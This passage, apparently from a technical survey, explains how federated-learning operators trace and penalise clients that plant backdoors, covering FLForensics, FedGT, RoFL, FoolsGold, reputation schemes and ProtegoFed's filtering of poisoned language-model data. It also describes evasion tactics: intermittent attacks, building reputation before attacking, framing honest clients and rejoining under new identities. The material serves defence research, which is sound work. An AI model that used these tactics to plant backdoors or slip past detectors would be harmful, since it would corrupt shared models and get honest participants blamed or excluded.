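The sum covers the stored rounds in which the client took part. For example, suppose the model has two weights, the gradient is (−3, 1) and the learning rate is 1. A client that sends (2, 0) gets a score of −(−3·2 + 1·0) = 6, because its update makes "bird" more likely. A client that sends (−1, 1) gets −(3 + 1) = −4.

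In their experiments, Jia and colleagues first scaled every update to length 1. The score then depends only on an update's direction, so attackers cannot change their scores by resizing their updates. But a client whose update barely moved the model can also get a high score.

Honest clients with many pictures of birds are a bigger problem, since their updates make the model more likely to call anything a bird. The server therefore calculates a control score for each client, s′ₖ, using the same formula and label but an unrelated input, such as random noise. A client with many bird pictures tends to score high on both, while an attacker scores high mainly on the reported picture. The server then does the following:

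1. It rescales both kinds of score so that they count equally, and groups clients with similar scores using HDBSCAN, the clustering algorithm in FLAME.
2. It treats every group with a positive average influence score as a suspect.
3. It divides the total control score of all clients in the suspect groups by their total influence score. The result is the pooled ratio.
4. It calculates the same ratio for each suspect group and flags the group if its ratio is no higher than the pooled one.
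5. It compares each client that HDBSCAN left ungrouped with the pooled ratio individually.

The table shows an invented case with three groups of ten clients. All the clients in a group have the same scores.

| Group | Influence score | Control score | Ratio | Flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers | 8 | 1 | 0.13 | Yes |
| Honest, many pictures of birds | 7 | 9 | 1.29 | No |
| Other honest clients | −1 | −1 | Not used | No |

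The other honest clients have negative influence scores, so they are not suspects. The pooled ratio of the remaining two groups is (10 + 90) / (80 + 70), or about 0.67, and only the attackers are below it.

As published, step 5 can flag honest clients because it does not require an ungrouped client's influence score to be positive. For example, an honest client with scores of −2 and 4 has a ratio of −2, so the server would flag it even though its updates made the mistake less likely. An operator should add the missing condition.

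### Confirming that the mistake was an attack

The pooled ratio is a weighted average of the suspect groups' ratios, so at least one group is always at or below it. As long as there is a suspect group, FLForensics flags at least one group, even if nobody attacked. In the invented case, suppose there are no attackers and a user reports an ordinary mistake, so the only suspects are the clients with many pictures of birds. Their ratio equals the pooled ratio, and the server flags all ten.

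In experiments where the attack failed, FLForensics flagged only honest clients. With a 2 × 2 pixel trigger, the attack success rate was 0.1%, and FLForensics flagged ten of the 80 honest clients and none of the 20 malicious ones. A black trigger that had no effect gave the same result.

The operator must therefore establish that the reported input is part of an attack before accusing anyone. Jia and colleagues propose a test that uses the same scores. If every suspect group has a ratio between 0.2 and 5, the operator should treat the reported input as an ordinary mistake, because it affected the scores in much the same way as the unrelated one. In the invented case, the attackers' ratio of 0.13 is outside this range, which indicates an attack. Without the attackers, the only ratio is 1.29, so the operator would accuse nobody.

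The researchers tried this test on 50 misclassified inputs from attacks and 50 ordinary mistakes. It correctly classified 96% of the attack inputs and 98% of the ordinary mistakes. That may not be accurate enough if attacks are rare. If users report 10,000 mistakes and 100 of them come from an attack, the test would, at these error rates, identify 96 of those 100 but also classify 198 ordinary mistakes as attacks, so only about a third of its alarms would be genuine. Operators should combine the test with other evidence, such as whether the suspected trigger causes the same mistake in other pictures.

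A malicious client could also submit a misleading report on purpose, by looking for an input whose scores happen to point to a competitor. Jia and colleagues leave the method's security against strategically crafted inputs to future work.

### How well the tracing worked

The researchers tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets. They usually used 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, but for ImageNet-Fruits, a set of fruit pictures, they used 40 clients, eight of them malicious. All clients took part in every round, the attackers attacked every time, and the server kept records of every tenth round. The researchers used the same three attacks that had often defeated FLDetector.

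FLForensics made no mistakes in 11 of the 15 combinations of dataset and attack. The table shows the other four.

| Dataset and attack | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 0 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
| Tweets, scaling | 2 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| Tweets, edge-case | 3 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| ImageNet-Fruits, edge-case | 1 of 32 | 1 of 8 |

Much of this high accuracy comes from the control score. Without it, FLForensics flagged nine or ten of the 80 honest clients in each attack on CIFAR-10. The method can also work after a defence has failed to keep the backdoor out. When the server had used the median or the trimmed mean during training, FLForensics flagged no honest clients on CIFAR-10 and missed at most two attackers. After training with FLAME, it flagged eight honest clients under the edge-case attack.

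Attackers can try to hide by attacking less often. In one experiment, each malicious client chose at random each round whether to attack or train honestly.

| Chance of attacking in a round | Attack success rate | Honest clients flagged | Malicious clients missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 68.2% | 0 of 80 | 0 of 20 |
| 80% | 61.2% | 0 of 80 | 1 of 20 |
| 50% | 54.5% | 1 of 80 | 2 of 20 |
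| 20% | 20.0% | 1 of 80 | 7 of 20 |

In the last row, the false negative rate is 35%, meaning seven attackers escaped. Jia and colleagues conclude that attackers face a dilemma, since hiding from FLForensics weakens the attack. That holds in these results, but a backdoor that works one time in five could still be useful, for example to an attacker who can try repeatedly. The seven who escaped could also continue their attack if training resumed.

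The experiments always had at least 10% malicious clients, on the grounds that attacks with fewer are ineffective. But Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted a backdoor with one enlarged update from a single client. The clustering required at least seven clients per group, so a lone attacker could not form its own group and might be grouped with honest clients. An enlarged update also moves the model far in one step, which makes the first-order approximation less accurate.

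Jia and colleagues prove that the scores separate attackers from honest clients, but the proof assumes much of its conclusion. In every stored round, each attacker's update must lower the loss on the reported input at least as much as any honest update does. The loss must also change linearly with the weights. An attacker that trains honestly in some rounds violates the first assumption. The case for FLForensics therefore depends mainly on its designers' own experiments, and there seem to be no independent tests.

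### Stored updates as evidence

For CIFAR-10, the server stored 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients, which took up 15.22 GB. With only ten stored rounds, the method still caught every attacker in one test, but it also flagged three honest clients. A model this small needs little storage, but for a model with a billion four-byte weights, the same 15,000 updates would take up about 60,000 GB.

Clients should not know in advance which rounds the server will store, because they could behave well in those rounds and attack in the others. The researchers did not test attackers who did this. Choosing the rounds at random, and only after the updates have arrived, would prevent it. The server also has to store more rounds when few clients take part in each one, because a phone that takes part once will otherwise probably leave no record. In the tests where the server selected only some clients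 each time, it stored every round.

Stored updates are also private data, since others may be able to reconstruct some of a client's training examples from them. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that someone who breaks into the server after training could read the whole archive. The operator could encrypt the archive and delete it on a set date, but could not trace a backdoor discovered after that.

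An operator that plans to penalise a client should also be able to prove that the client sent the update. Clients could digitally sign their updates, which would prevent a client from denying that it sent an update and the operator from inventing one. A reviewer with the stored models and the reported input could then recalculate the scores.

Even a correct score is not evidence of intent. The malicious clients in this research include honest participants' devices that an attacker has taken over, and a hospital that accidentally mislabelled some scans might score much like an attacker. The evidence may be good enough to exclude a client during an investigation, but not to conclude that its owner cheated.

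### When the server sees only a sum

With secure aggregation, the server has no individual updates to store. Suppose clients A, B and C want to send 2, 3 and 10. Each pair agrees on a random mask, which one of them adds and the other subtracts:

| Client | Update | Mask shared by A and B | Mask shared by A and C | Mask shared by B and C | Number sent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | +50 | −20 | – | 32 |
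| B | 3 | −50 | – | +70 | 23 |
| C | 10 | – | +20 | −70 | −40 |
| Total | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The server obtains a total of 15, but the total would be the same if A had sent 10 and C had sent 2, or if all three had sent 5. Even an operator who knew that one client had sent 10 could not tell which one.

The operator can still use saved global models to find the rounds that pushed the model towards the reported mistake. If different clients took part in different rounds, the operator can look for clients who were present in all of those rounds. This doesn't help when every client takes part in every round, as hospitals or banks may do.

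Another option is to divide the clients into small groups and use secure aggregation within each. Nath and Kasyap (2026) do this in *CQSA*, a design for quantum networks, with random groups of four or five clients that change every round. The server compares the groups' totals and rejects every outlying group as a whole, including any honest members. With four attackers among 20 clients and groups of five, an honest client would share a group with at least one attacker about 65% of the time.

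### Testing overlapping groups

If each client belongs to more than one group, the server can often work out which member is responsible. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, base their method on group testing, which was developed to find a few infected people or faulty items without testing each one. In a simple version, nine clients form a grid:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
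| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Row 1 | A | B | C |
| Row 2 | D | E | F |
| Row 3 | G | H | I |

Each row and each column is a group, so the server receives six totals of three updates each. If F is malicious and the tests are accurate, only row 2 and column 3 test positive. Every client except F belongs to at least one group that tests negative, so F must be the attacker.

With two attackers, A and E, the first two rows and columns test positive. The results would be the same if B and D were the attackers, so the server has four suspects, two of whom are honest. If A, E and I are all malicious, every group tests positive and the server cannot clear anyone.

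The tests can also be wrong. If column 3 wrongly tests negative when F is malicious, only row 2 is positive, and D, E and F look equally suspicious. FedGT therefore calculates how likely each client is to be malicious given all the results, assuming each test has a 5% chance of error. One version flags clients whose probability passes a cut-off. Another estimates the number of attackers from the number of negative tests and flags that many clients, starting with the most suspicious.

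Overlapping groups can leak private data if the operator chooses them badly. A server that knows the total for clients A, B and C and the total for A and B can subtract one from the other to get C's update. In the grid, no combination of totals isolates fewer than three clients. Xhemrishi and colleagues used eight groups of four for 15 clients, which gives as much privacy as secure aggregation with four clients.

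They tested label-flipping attacks, in which malicious clients mislabel an entire class. The attackers labelled horses as deer in CIFAR-10 and melanomas as harmless moles in a collection of skin images. The server ran the group tests once, in the fifth round, and excluded the flagged clients from then on. The table gives the results when five of the 15 clients were malicious, including results for an ideal server that knew which five they were.

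| Measure | No defence | FedGT, cut-off | FedGT, estimated number | Attackers known |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Horses classified as deer | 38.4% | 5.3% | 18.6% | 3.7% |
| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 76.5% | 79.5% | 80.5% |
| Melanomas classified as moles | 38.7% | 17.7% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
| Accuracy on skin images | 60.3% | 54.9% | 61.4% | 61.0% |

The cut-off version almost eliminated the attack on CIFAR-10, but on skin images accuracy was lower than with no defence. The skin images differed greatly between clients, and this version excluded too many honest ones. About a fifth of the group tests on these images were wrong. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that removing honest clients with extreme data sometimes improved the model, but it would be unfair to treat those clients as attackers.

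The group test is poorly suited to backdoors. The server measured how well each group's combined model classified 100 ordinary examples, and declared the best-performing cluster of groups free of attackers. A backdoor with a trigger barely affects how the model classifies ordinary examples. The test also clears at least one group every time, so if every group contains an attacker, some attackers may escape.

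FedGT can use any test on the groups' models, so an operator who knows the trigger could test them on pictures containing it instead. Doing this after training has ended requires stored group totals. The operator could also calculate influence scores from those totals, because the score of a sum of updates is the sum of their scores. A group whose clients score 8, −1 and −1 would score 6. Neither paper tested this combination.

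The group testing round used only about twice as much communication as ordinary secure aggregation. But a single round of tests misses a malicious client that happens to behave well during that round, and more rounds use more communication and give the server more information about each client.

### Proving that an update is within bounds

Clients can also prove that their hidden updates satisfy a rule. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, limit the length of each update, which prevents model replacement by a single enlarged one. The client first sends a commitment to each number w in its update:

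c = gʷ · hʳ

The values g and h are public, and r is a secret random mask. The server cannot work out w from c, and the client cannot later claim to have committed to a different number. Multiplying two commitments adds the numbers inside them:

(gʷ¹ · hʳ¹) · (gʷ² · hʳ²) = gʷ¹⁺ʷ² · hʳ¹⁺ʳ²

The server can combine the clients' commitments, remove the total mask and recover the sum of the updates. Each client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that its committed update is within the bound and reveals nothing else about it. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

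A failed check is strong evidence, because the bound is public and an honest client can shorten its update to fit. Lycklama and colleagues suggest a bound of 1.5 times the median length that clients report. A client with unusual data may lose some influence, but it won't fail the check unless its software is faulty. RoFL is less helpful against clients that sabotage the masks. The server detects that the total is wrong, but it abandons the round and tries again with other clients instead of identifying the client responsible.

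A client on a fast machine took 5.5 seconds to produce proofs for 8,192 weights, and the server took 0.57 seconds to check them. At that rate, the client would need about three minutes for a network with 273,000 weights. If the rule limits each weight separately, the server can save time by checking a random sample that it chooses after the client has committed. If 5% of the weights break the rule, a sample of 100 has about a 0.6% chance of missing them all.

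*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) lets clients check one another. Each client splits its update and its proof into secret shares and sends them to the other clients. To share the number 7, for example, it could pick the line 7 + 3x and give the values 10, 13 and 16 to three other clients. A client with one value learns nothing about the 7, but any two values determine the line. In practice, the client uses a curve that takes more values to determine, so that even all the malicious clients together cannot recover its update. The clients add up their shares of the valid updates, and the server reconstructs only the total.

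EIFFeL can enforce almost any public rule that a program can apply to one update at a time. With 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, it took 2.4 seconds per round to train a handwriting model. The server can correct false answers from malicious checkers as long as malicious clients make up less than about a third of the total, so they cannot get an honest client's valid update rejected.

However, that guarantee assumes that honest updates satisfy the rule. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues reason that a client whose update fails has no incentive to take part, since it can check the update beforehand. This is reasonable for a limit on the update's length. But if the rule compared each update's direction with a standard, an honest client with unusual data, such as a children's hospital, might fail every time and have no legitimate way to contribute.

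### Splitting trust between two servers

*ELSA*, by Rathee, Shen and colleagues, uses two servers run by different organisations to do similar checks, and ran up to 305 times faster than RoFL. Each client splits its update into two parts and sends one to each server. To send the number 7, for example, it could send 100 to one server and −93 to the other. Neither part reveals anything about the update on its own, but together the servers can calculate each update's length, reject any that are too long and add up the rest.

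Updates stay private as long as at least one server is honest. However, a malicious server can corrupt the length check or the total, so an accusation against a client is reliable only if both servers followed the procedure. An operator that runs one of the servers would need to show that they did.

Two servers could in principle also trace a backdoor without revealing anyone's update, if they had stored their parts of each update. Suppose a client's update to one weight is 7, split into 100 and −93, and the gradient for that weight is 2. Each server multiplies its part by 2, which gives 200 and −186, and the results add up to 14, the same as 2 · 7. The servers could use this method to calculate an influence score for each client. ELSA itself checks only the length of updates, but Rathee and colleagues say its techniques extend to other checks that treat each client separately.

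The methods reveal different things about clients, and so give an operator different grounds for accusing one.

| Method | What the operator learns | Grounds for accusing a client |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary secure aggregation | The total of all updates | None |
| FedGT | The total of each group | The client's groups tested positive |
| RoFL | The overall total, each update's reported length and whether each proof is valid | The client's proof failed |
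| EIFFeL | The overall total and which updates satisfy the rule | The client's update broke the rule |
| ELSA | The overall total and which updates are too long | The client's update was too long |

### Why a bounded update can still carry a backdoor

A limit on the length of updates restricts how far a client can move the model in one round, but not the direction. Suppose one of 30 equally weighted clients is malicious and always sends an update of the maximum length in the same direction. After 75 rounds, it has moved the model by 75/30, or 2.5, times the maximum length of a single update. Nothing cancels this movement if the honest clients have no data that pull the model back.

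Lycklama and colleagues tested this with one malicious client that took part in every round. When the target was common, such as ordinary sevens that the attacker wanted the model to read as ones, a suitable bound kept the backdoor's success rate below 10%, since honest clients had plenty of correctly labelled sevens. When the target was the European style of seven, which few honest clients had, the success rate reached 50% after 75 rounds. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the backdoor for Southwest Airlines planes took about 500 rounds to reach the same rate. Adding an artificial trigger to common pictures made them behave like rare ones, and attacks that had previously failed succeeded.

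Under a tight bound, attackers that mislabelled some of their data and then trained normally were often nearly as successful as those that manipulated their updates. Because these clients follow the protocol, their proofs are valid, and RoFL, EIFFeL and ELSA give the operator no reason to suspect them.

Lycklama and colleagues still consider length limits valuable because they stop attacks that need only one round. They argue that in a large population of phones, an attacker would need to control more than 1% of the devices to take part consistently. In a federation of 15 hospitals, however, one malicious hospital can take part in every round. Length limits therefore offer less protection against slow attacks by institutions, and an operator who also hides the institutions' individual updates will have little evidence for tracing such an attack.

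## Excluding clients, reducing their influence and keeping them out

A client that planted a backdoor may attack again in the next round. Dropping its latest update does not prevent this, so the operator may want to penalise the client itself. The table lists the non-monetary penalties from mildest to most severe.

| Penalty | What the server does | What an honest client loses if the operator is wrong |
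| --- | --- | --- |
| Lower weight | Counts the client's updates for less in the average | Part of its influence on the model |
| Probation | Scores the client's updates but gives them little or no weight until it has built up a clean record | Most of its influence for a while |
| Temporary suspension | Stops selecting the client for a set number of rounds | All its influence for that time |
| Loss of access | Stops sending the client new versions of the model | Its influence and the benefit of later training |
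| Permanent ban | Never selects the client again | Everything, unless an appeal succeeds |

How much a penalty hurts depends on the client. Someone whose phone no longer takes part in training will probably never notice. A hospital that uses the model to read scans could be harmed more by losing access to new versions than by losing its influence on them.

*Managing Federated Learning on Decentralized Infrastructures as a Reputation-based Collaborative Workflow* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes projects whose members have agreed beforehand to work together from projects that recruit strangers with rewards. Members with an agreement can write the penalties into it. A project that recruits strangers has no initial basis for trusting them, so it has to build up a record of each participant.

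### Reputation scores

A reputation score sums up a client's record in one number, which the server can use to set the weight of its updates. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* combines such a score with a detector in a defence called FedBBA. The detector searches for a direction along which a few updates lie far from the rest, groups the clients by their positions along it and marks some of them as suspicious. A suspicious client's reputation R then falls by a fixed proportion δ, and every other client's rises by a proportion γ, up to a maximum:

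penalty: R_new = R − δR

reward: R_new = min(R + γR, R_max)

The server weights each update in proportion to R + s, where s is a score for the update itself and is lower if the update looks poisoned.

The table follows three invented clients. Reputations start at 0.5 and can rise to 1, the reward is 10%, the penalty is 50% and the detector makes no mistakes. The patient attacker behaves well for three rounds and attacks in rounds 4 and 5.

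| Reputation | Honest client | Constant attacker | Patient attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After round 1 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| After round 2 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.61 |
| After round 3 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| After round 4 | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.33 |
| After round 5 | 0.81 | 0.02 | 0.17 |

FedBBA sets the weights for a round before it changes the reputations. It therefore weights the patient attacker's first malicious update using a reputation of 0.67, compared with 0.50 for the constant attacker's.

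The patient attacker could also alternate between attacking and behaving well. Eight clean rounds more than double a reputation, since 1.1⁸ is about 2.14. A client with a reputation of 1 could attack, drop to 0.5, behave well for eight rounds and attack again with its reputation restored, even if the detector caught every attack. A harsher penalty would lengthen this cycle, but it would also slow the recovery of honest clients flagged by mistake. With these settings, any client flagged in more than about 12% of its rounds loses reputation faster than it regains it, whether or not the flags are correct.

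FedBBA's game-theoretic model also implies that an attacker benefits from building a good reputation. The attacker chooses the share ρ of its data to poison so as to maximise (R + θ − λρ) · ρ, where R is its reputation and θ and λ are settings of the detector. Poisoning more data strengthens the backdoor but lowers the update's weight, so the attacker does best with ρ = (R + θ) / (2λ). With θ = 0.6 and λ = 1, a client with a reputation of 0.1 would poison 35% of its data, and one with a reputation of 1 would poison 80%.

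Lower weights work only if the server also limits the length of updates, since a client can otherwise enlarge its update to compensate.

The experiments used pictures of traffic signs and 300 clients, 40 of which took part in each of 100 rounds. Up to 30% of the participants were malicious. Across three types of attack on two datasets, the final attack success rate was between 1.1% and 11%, compared with 100% without a defence. Main-task accuracy was about 95% to 98%. In one test, the backdoor never worked in the first 18 rounds but succeeded 10.8% of the time by round 100. An operator who trains for longer should check whether the rate keeps rising.

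A client's starting reputation combines the share of its past actions that were correct with a measure of how stable its gradients are, and the paper recommends weighting the two equally. The published stability measure needs correcting because it is a variance, which rises as gradients become less stable, so erratic clients would get higher reputations. The evidence for equal weights is also weak. The attack success rate was 16% with equal weights, then 22%, 41%, 21% and 45% as the weights moved away from equality in small steps. Such jumps suggest that chance had a large effect on the results.

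### FoolsGold: penalising updates that are too similar

Most detectors suspect clients whose updates differ from the rest. FoolsGold, a defence against Sybils from *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018), instead suspects clients whose updates are too similar. Sybils share a goal, while honest clients have different data, so the Sybils' updates should resemble one another more.

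Sybils can overwhelm ordinary averaging even when most clients are honest. Fung and colleagues trained a model to read handwritten digits with ten honest clients, each holding a single digit. An attacker then added clients that held pictures of ones labelled as sevens. One such client made the model read 35.9% of ones as sevens, and two raised the figure to 96.2%. Two were enough because they outnumbered the only honest client that had any ones.

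FoolsGold sets the weights as follows:

1. It adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far. Two Sybils' updates may differ in any one round by chance, but their totals should point the same way.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. It can restrict this to the weights that matter most to the model's output, so that Sybils cannot disguise themselves by changing irrelevant ones.
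3. It finds each client's highest similarity to any other client, v.
4. It "pardons" clients that resemble a more suspicious client. If v is higher for client j than for client i, it multiplies their similarity by vᵢ/vⱼ when it scores client i.
5. It gives each client a weight of one minus its highest remaining similarity, and rescales the weights so that the largest is 1.
6. It pushes the weights towards 0 or 1 with the formula ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5, where a is the weight from step 5, and cuts off anything outside that range.

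Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. One honest client has a similarity of 0.6 to both of them because its data happen to be related, and another honest client has a similarity of 0.1 to every other client.

| Client | Highest similarity | Weight without the pardon | Weight with the pardon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each Sybil | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest client with related data | 0.60 | 0.28 | 1 |
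| Other honest client | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The pardon protects the client with related data because the Sybils resemble each other more than they resemble that client. The pardon would not help two honest hospitals that serve the same town and have a similarity of 0.95. Neither is more suspicious than the other, so FoolsGold would give both a weight of 0. Alharbi, Marcolino and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Knowledge Distillation in Federated Learning*, also warn that FoolsGold can penalise honest clients with similar data.

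In Fung and colleagues' tests, FoolsGold stopped an attack by 990 Sybils on a federation with ten honest clients. With five Sybils, it kept the attack's success below 1% on handwritten digits and faces, whether the clients' data were very different or drawn from the same source. These figures don't measure how much influence similar honest clients lost.

FoolsGold performed worst against a lone attacker, because it detects attackers by their resemblance to each other. In one such test, on network-intrusion data, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker. Fung and colleagues therefore recommend combining FoolsGold with a defence designed for small numbers of attackers.

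Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation when there are many clients, as *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out. Going from 1,000 clients to 100,000 increases the number of pairs from about 500,000 to about five billion.

### FedDefender: lowering weight as suspicion rises

*FedDefender* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) lowers a client's weight according to how often its model behaves unusually. The server generates random inputs, runs every client's model on them and records which neurons activate. For each input, it flags the client whose activation pattern differs most from the others. A client's suspicion score is the share of inputs on which it was flagged.

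FedDefender penalises a client by changing the number of training examples that FedAvg uses to set its weight. If c is above a threshold, normally 0.5, the number becomes zero. Otherwise it becomes:

n_new = n_min · (1 − c)

Here n_min is the smallest number of examples that any client reported. In Gill and colleagues' example, ten clients take part and the server generates 100 inputs. It identifies client 3 on 60 of them and clients 1 and 7 on 20 each. If every client has 1,000 examples, the server leaves client 3 out of the average, counts clients 1 and 7 as if they had 800 examples each, and counts the other seven at their full 1,000. Clients 1 and 7 each have 9.3% of the total weight instead of 10%.

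In tests with one attacker among 20 or 30 clients, FedDefender reduced the attack success rate to about 10%. The attacker claimed to have 20 times as many examples as it did. Without this false claim, the backdoor failed even with no defence. FedDefender also produced hardly any false positives when all 20 clients were honest. However, the data were divided at random, so no client had unusual data.

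Only the full penalty worked. The backdoor survived when the server merely reduced the attacker's weight. This is a serious problem if there are several attackers, because the server names one client per input and the scores add up to 1, so at most one client can score above 0.5. Two equally suspicious attackers would each score at most 0.5, and both would stay in the average. The operator could lower the threshold, but honest clients with unusual data would then be more likely to exceed it. Gill and colleagues leave multiple attackers and non-IID data to future work.

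### Withholding the new model

A client whose weight has been reduced can still study the global model and adapt its attack. Alharbi and colleagues' defence, Robust Knowledge Distillation, therefore withholds new versions of the model from suspects. The server measures how closely each client's model aligns with the global one and groups clients with similar scores. It treats the group with the highest average score as honest and the rest as malicious. It combines the honest models closest to the median into a new global model, then adjusts it to match those models' average outputs on unlabelled images, a technique called knowledge distillation.

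Suspected clients do not receive the result and continue training from their own latest models until the server classifies them as honest again. In tests with 30 clients, of which 20%, 40% or 60% were malicious, the defence kept the attack success rate below 17% and main-task accuracy above 80%. The server needed its own unlabelled pictures, equal to 16% of the training data, which many operators would not have.

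Wrongly excluded clients could find it hard to return. An excluded honest client keeps training an old model on its own data while the global model changes, so the two may diverge. Readmission depends on how closely they align, so the exclusion itself could make the client look more suspicious. Alharbi and colleagues measured the global model's accuracy and the attack's success, but these measures don't show how many honest clients were kept out this way.

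The rule for choosing the honest group adds to this risk. The group must at first contain at least a fifth of the clients, but this minimum size falls by one each round until it reaches two. With 30 clients, it falls from six to two in four rounds. After that, the server could treat two very well-aligned clients as the only honest ones and withhold the model from the other 28.

In a secret version of the defence, the server doesn't tell suspects that it has flagged them, and instead of withholding the model, it sends them a copy with a little random noise added. The secrecy is meant to give attackers less reason to change their methods. Average accuracy was almost the same as in the open version.

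It is a weak argument for this form of the penalty. The noise has a total length of about 0.0001 across a network with roughly 11 million weights, so the suspect receives practically the same model as everyone else and can still study it and prepare a new attack. An attacker with two identities can also compare the copies they receive, and a difference would reveal that the server had flagged at least one of the identities.

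Stronger noise would hinder attackers more, but a wrongly flagged hospital might use the damaged model to read scans without knowing that anything was wrong. Even with harmless noise, the hospital would keep spending time on training that the server ignored, and it couldn't appeal or look for a fault in its data. An operator might justify a few rounds of secrecy while it gathers evidence, but it should never secretly give a client a worse model to use on real cases.

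### How false flags add up

A detector that wrongly flags an honest client in only 1% of rounds can still be too unreliable to use for bans. Over 50 rounds, the chance that it flags that client at least once is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The table shows what happens to 90 honest clients that take part in every round, assuming false flags are independent.

| Rule | Chance that an honest client is banned | Honest clients banned, on average |
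| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban at the first flag | 39% | 36 of 90 |
| Ban at the second flag | 8.9% | 8 of 90 |
| Ban at the third flag | 1.4% | 1 of 90 |

Waiting for the third flag before excluding a client lets few extra malicious updates through if the server drops each flagged update in the meantime. Suppose the detector catches 80% of malicious updates. An attacker who attacks every round would get an average of 0.75 malicious updates into the model before its third flag, compared with 0.25 before its first. This is acceptable if each update does little harm, which again requires a length limit.

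Flags also have to expire, because over 1,000 rounds an honest client would collect ten false flags on average, and 99.7% of honest clients would reach three. The operator could count only the flags from a client's last 50 rounds.

These calculations assume that flags are independent, but in practice they tend to fall on the same few clients, because a client's data change little from one round to the next. Suppose the average error is still 1%, but five of the 90 honest clients are flagged in 18% of rounds and the other 85 never are. Each of the five then has a 99.7% chance of reaching three flags in 50 rounds, so the rule would almost certainly ban all five, compared with the one honest client it would be expected to ban if flags were independent.

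The five honest clients that FedMAST rejected 83% of the time would have collected three flags in about four rounds. Counting flags can't solve this, because each new flag mostly repeats the information in the first. Before banning a client, the operator needs a different kind of evidence, such as a test of the client's model with a working trigger.

### What the model loses with a client

Clients with unusual data are often the only ones with examples of a particular group. In Fung and colleagues' digit experiment, banning the client that held the pictures of ones would have removed every example of that digit from training. In their tests, Multi-Krum, a variant of Krum, wrongly excluded honest clients because those clients' updates varied more than the Sybils' did.

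Excluding a client can greatly reduce accuracy for a small group while barely changing overall accuracy. Suppose 3% of a medical model's patients are children and the operator bans the only children's hospital. If accuracy for children falls from 93% to 70%, their error rate more than quadruples, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.7 percentage points. The operator might therefore think that removing the suspect did little harm.

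The server may be unable to detect this if it has no pictures of children. Before a ban becomes final, the operator could train one version of the model with the hospital and one without it, and ask the hospital to test both. The hospital has an interest in the result, so an independent auditor should check the test. If the model needs the hospital's data but the operator still distrusts its updates, giving them a lower weight and strictly limiting their length may be better than a ban.

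### Honest clients with poisoned data

A client can plant a backdoor without knowing it. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ProtegoFed*, studied organisations that jointly train a language model on material from their users. Every organisation followed the protocol honestly, but malicious users submitted examples containing a trigger, which taught the model to insert a link to a harmful website.

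In the main experiments, each of the 25 clients had 10% poisoned data. On one question-answering dataset, a trigger made of inserted nonsense words worked 98.1% of the time without a defence, 96.8% with Krum, 97.3% with the median and 98.2% with FreqFed. The defences did similarly poorly against most other attacks because they look for clients that differ from the rest. Here every client had poisoned data, so correctly identifying and banning all those responsible would leave no clients.

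Rejecting whole updates would also waste the 90% of the data that was clean. ProtegoFed removes individual examples instead, once, before training begins:

1. Each client calculates how every example would change part of the model. It converts these gradients into frequencies, much as audio software splits a sound into low and high notes, because poisoned examples tend to stand out in this form.
2. It groups its examples and sends the server the centre of the largest group.
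3. The server groups the centres from all clients and calculates the centre of the largest group. This prevents a few heavily poisoned clients from setting the standard.
4. Each client groups its examples again with the server's centre included. It keeps the group that contains this centre and removes the rest.

The method found between 92% and 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all the main tests. Where it found 92%, about a quarter of the examples it removed were clean, judging by the reported scores. Accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of the undefended model.

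ProtegoFed relies on clients that want to remove poisoned data. A malicious client could skip the filter, so Zhao and colleagues recommend using it alongside defences against malicious clients. Before banning a client, an operator can suspend it, explain which behaviour was found and ask it to clean its data with ProtegoFed, which an honest client has good reason to do. If the backdoor returns afterwards, the client may still be innocent, but the operator has better grounds for keeping it out.

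### Getting an honest client banned

If bans are easy to trigger, an attacker can use them against a competitor. Under FoolsGold, for example, an attacker might use a Sybil to copy the direction of a hospital's updates. The server would find the two clients highly similar and reduce both weights to zero, so the federation would lose a real hospital while the attacker would lose only a fake client. Similarity is symmetric, so the server can't tell from the score which client copied the other.

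The attacker first needs to know what to copy. Clients normally see the change in the global model but not one another's updates, which makes an accurate copy difficult in a large federation. It might be feasible with only two or three clients, or with public data similar to the hospital's.

Sybils could also get real clients flagged by sending many similar, harmless-looking updates, which a clustering defence may mistake for those of the honest majority. Someone could also get the hospital flagged by poisoning its data. The malicious users in the ProtegoFed experiments wanted to plant a backdoor, but a competitor could supply the same poisoned examples to have the hospital blamed. The operator would then be wrong to blame the hospital, even though the detector had correctly flagged its update.

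The experiments on these defences measure damage to the model, so they provide little evidence of how easily an attacker could frame an honest client. An operator can reduce this risk by treating similar or unusual updates as reasons to investigate, not as proof, and by checking when each client joined. If a hospital has taken part for two years and a client sending nearly identical updates joined last week, the newer client is more likely to be the attacker.

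### Returning under a new identity

A banned client may rejoin. *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning* (Szeląg, Chin and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 20 clients that trained a model to predict diabetes from survey answers. The malicious clients first sent updates full of random noise. When the server detected and disconnected them, they reconnected at once and switched to a subtler attack called "a little is enough".

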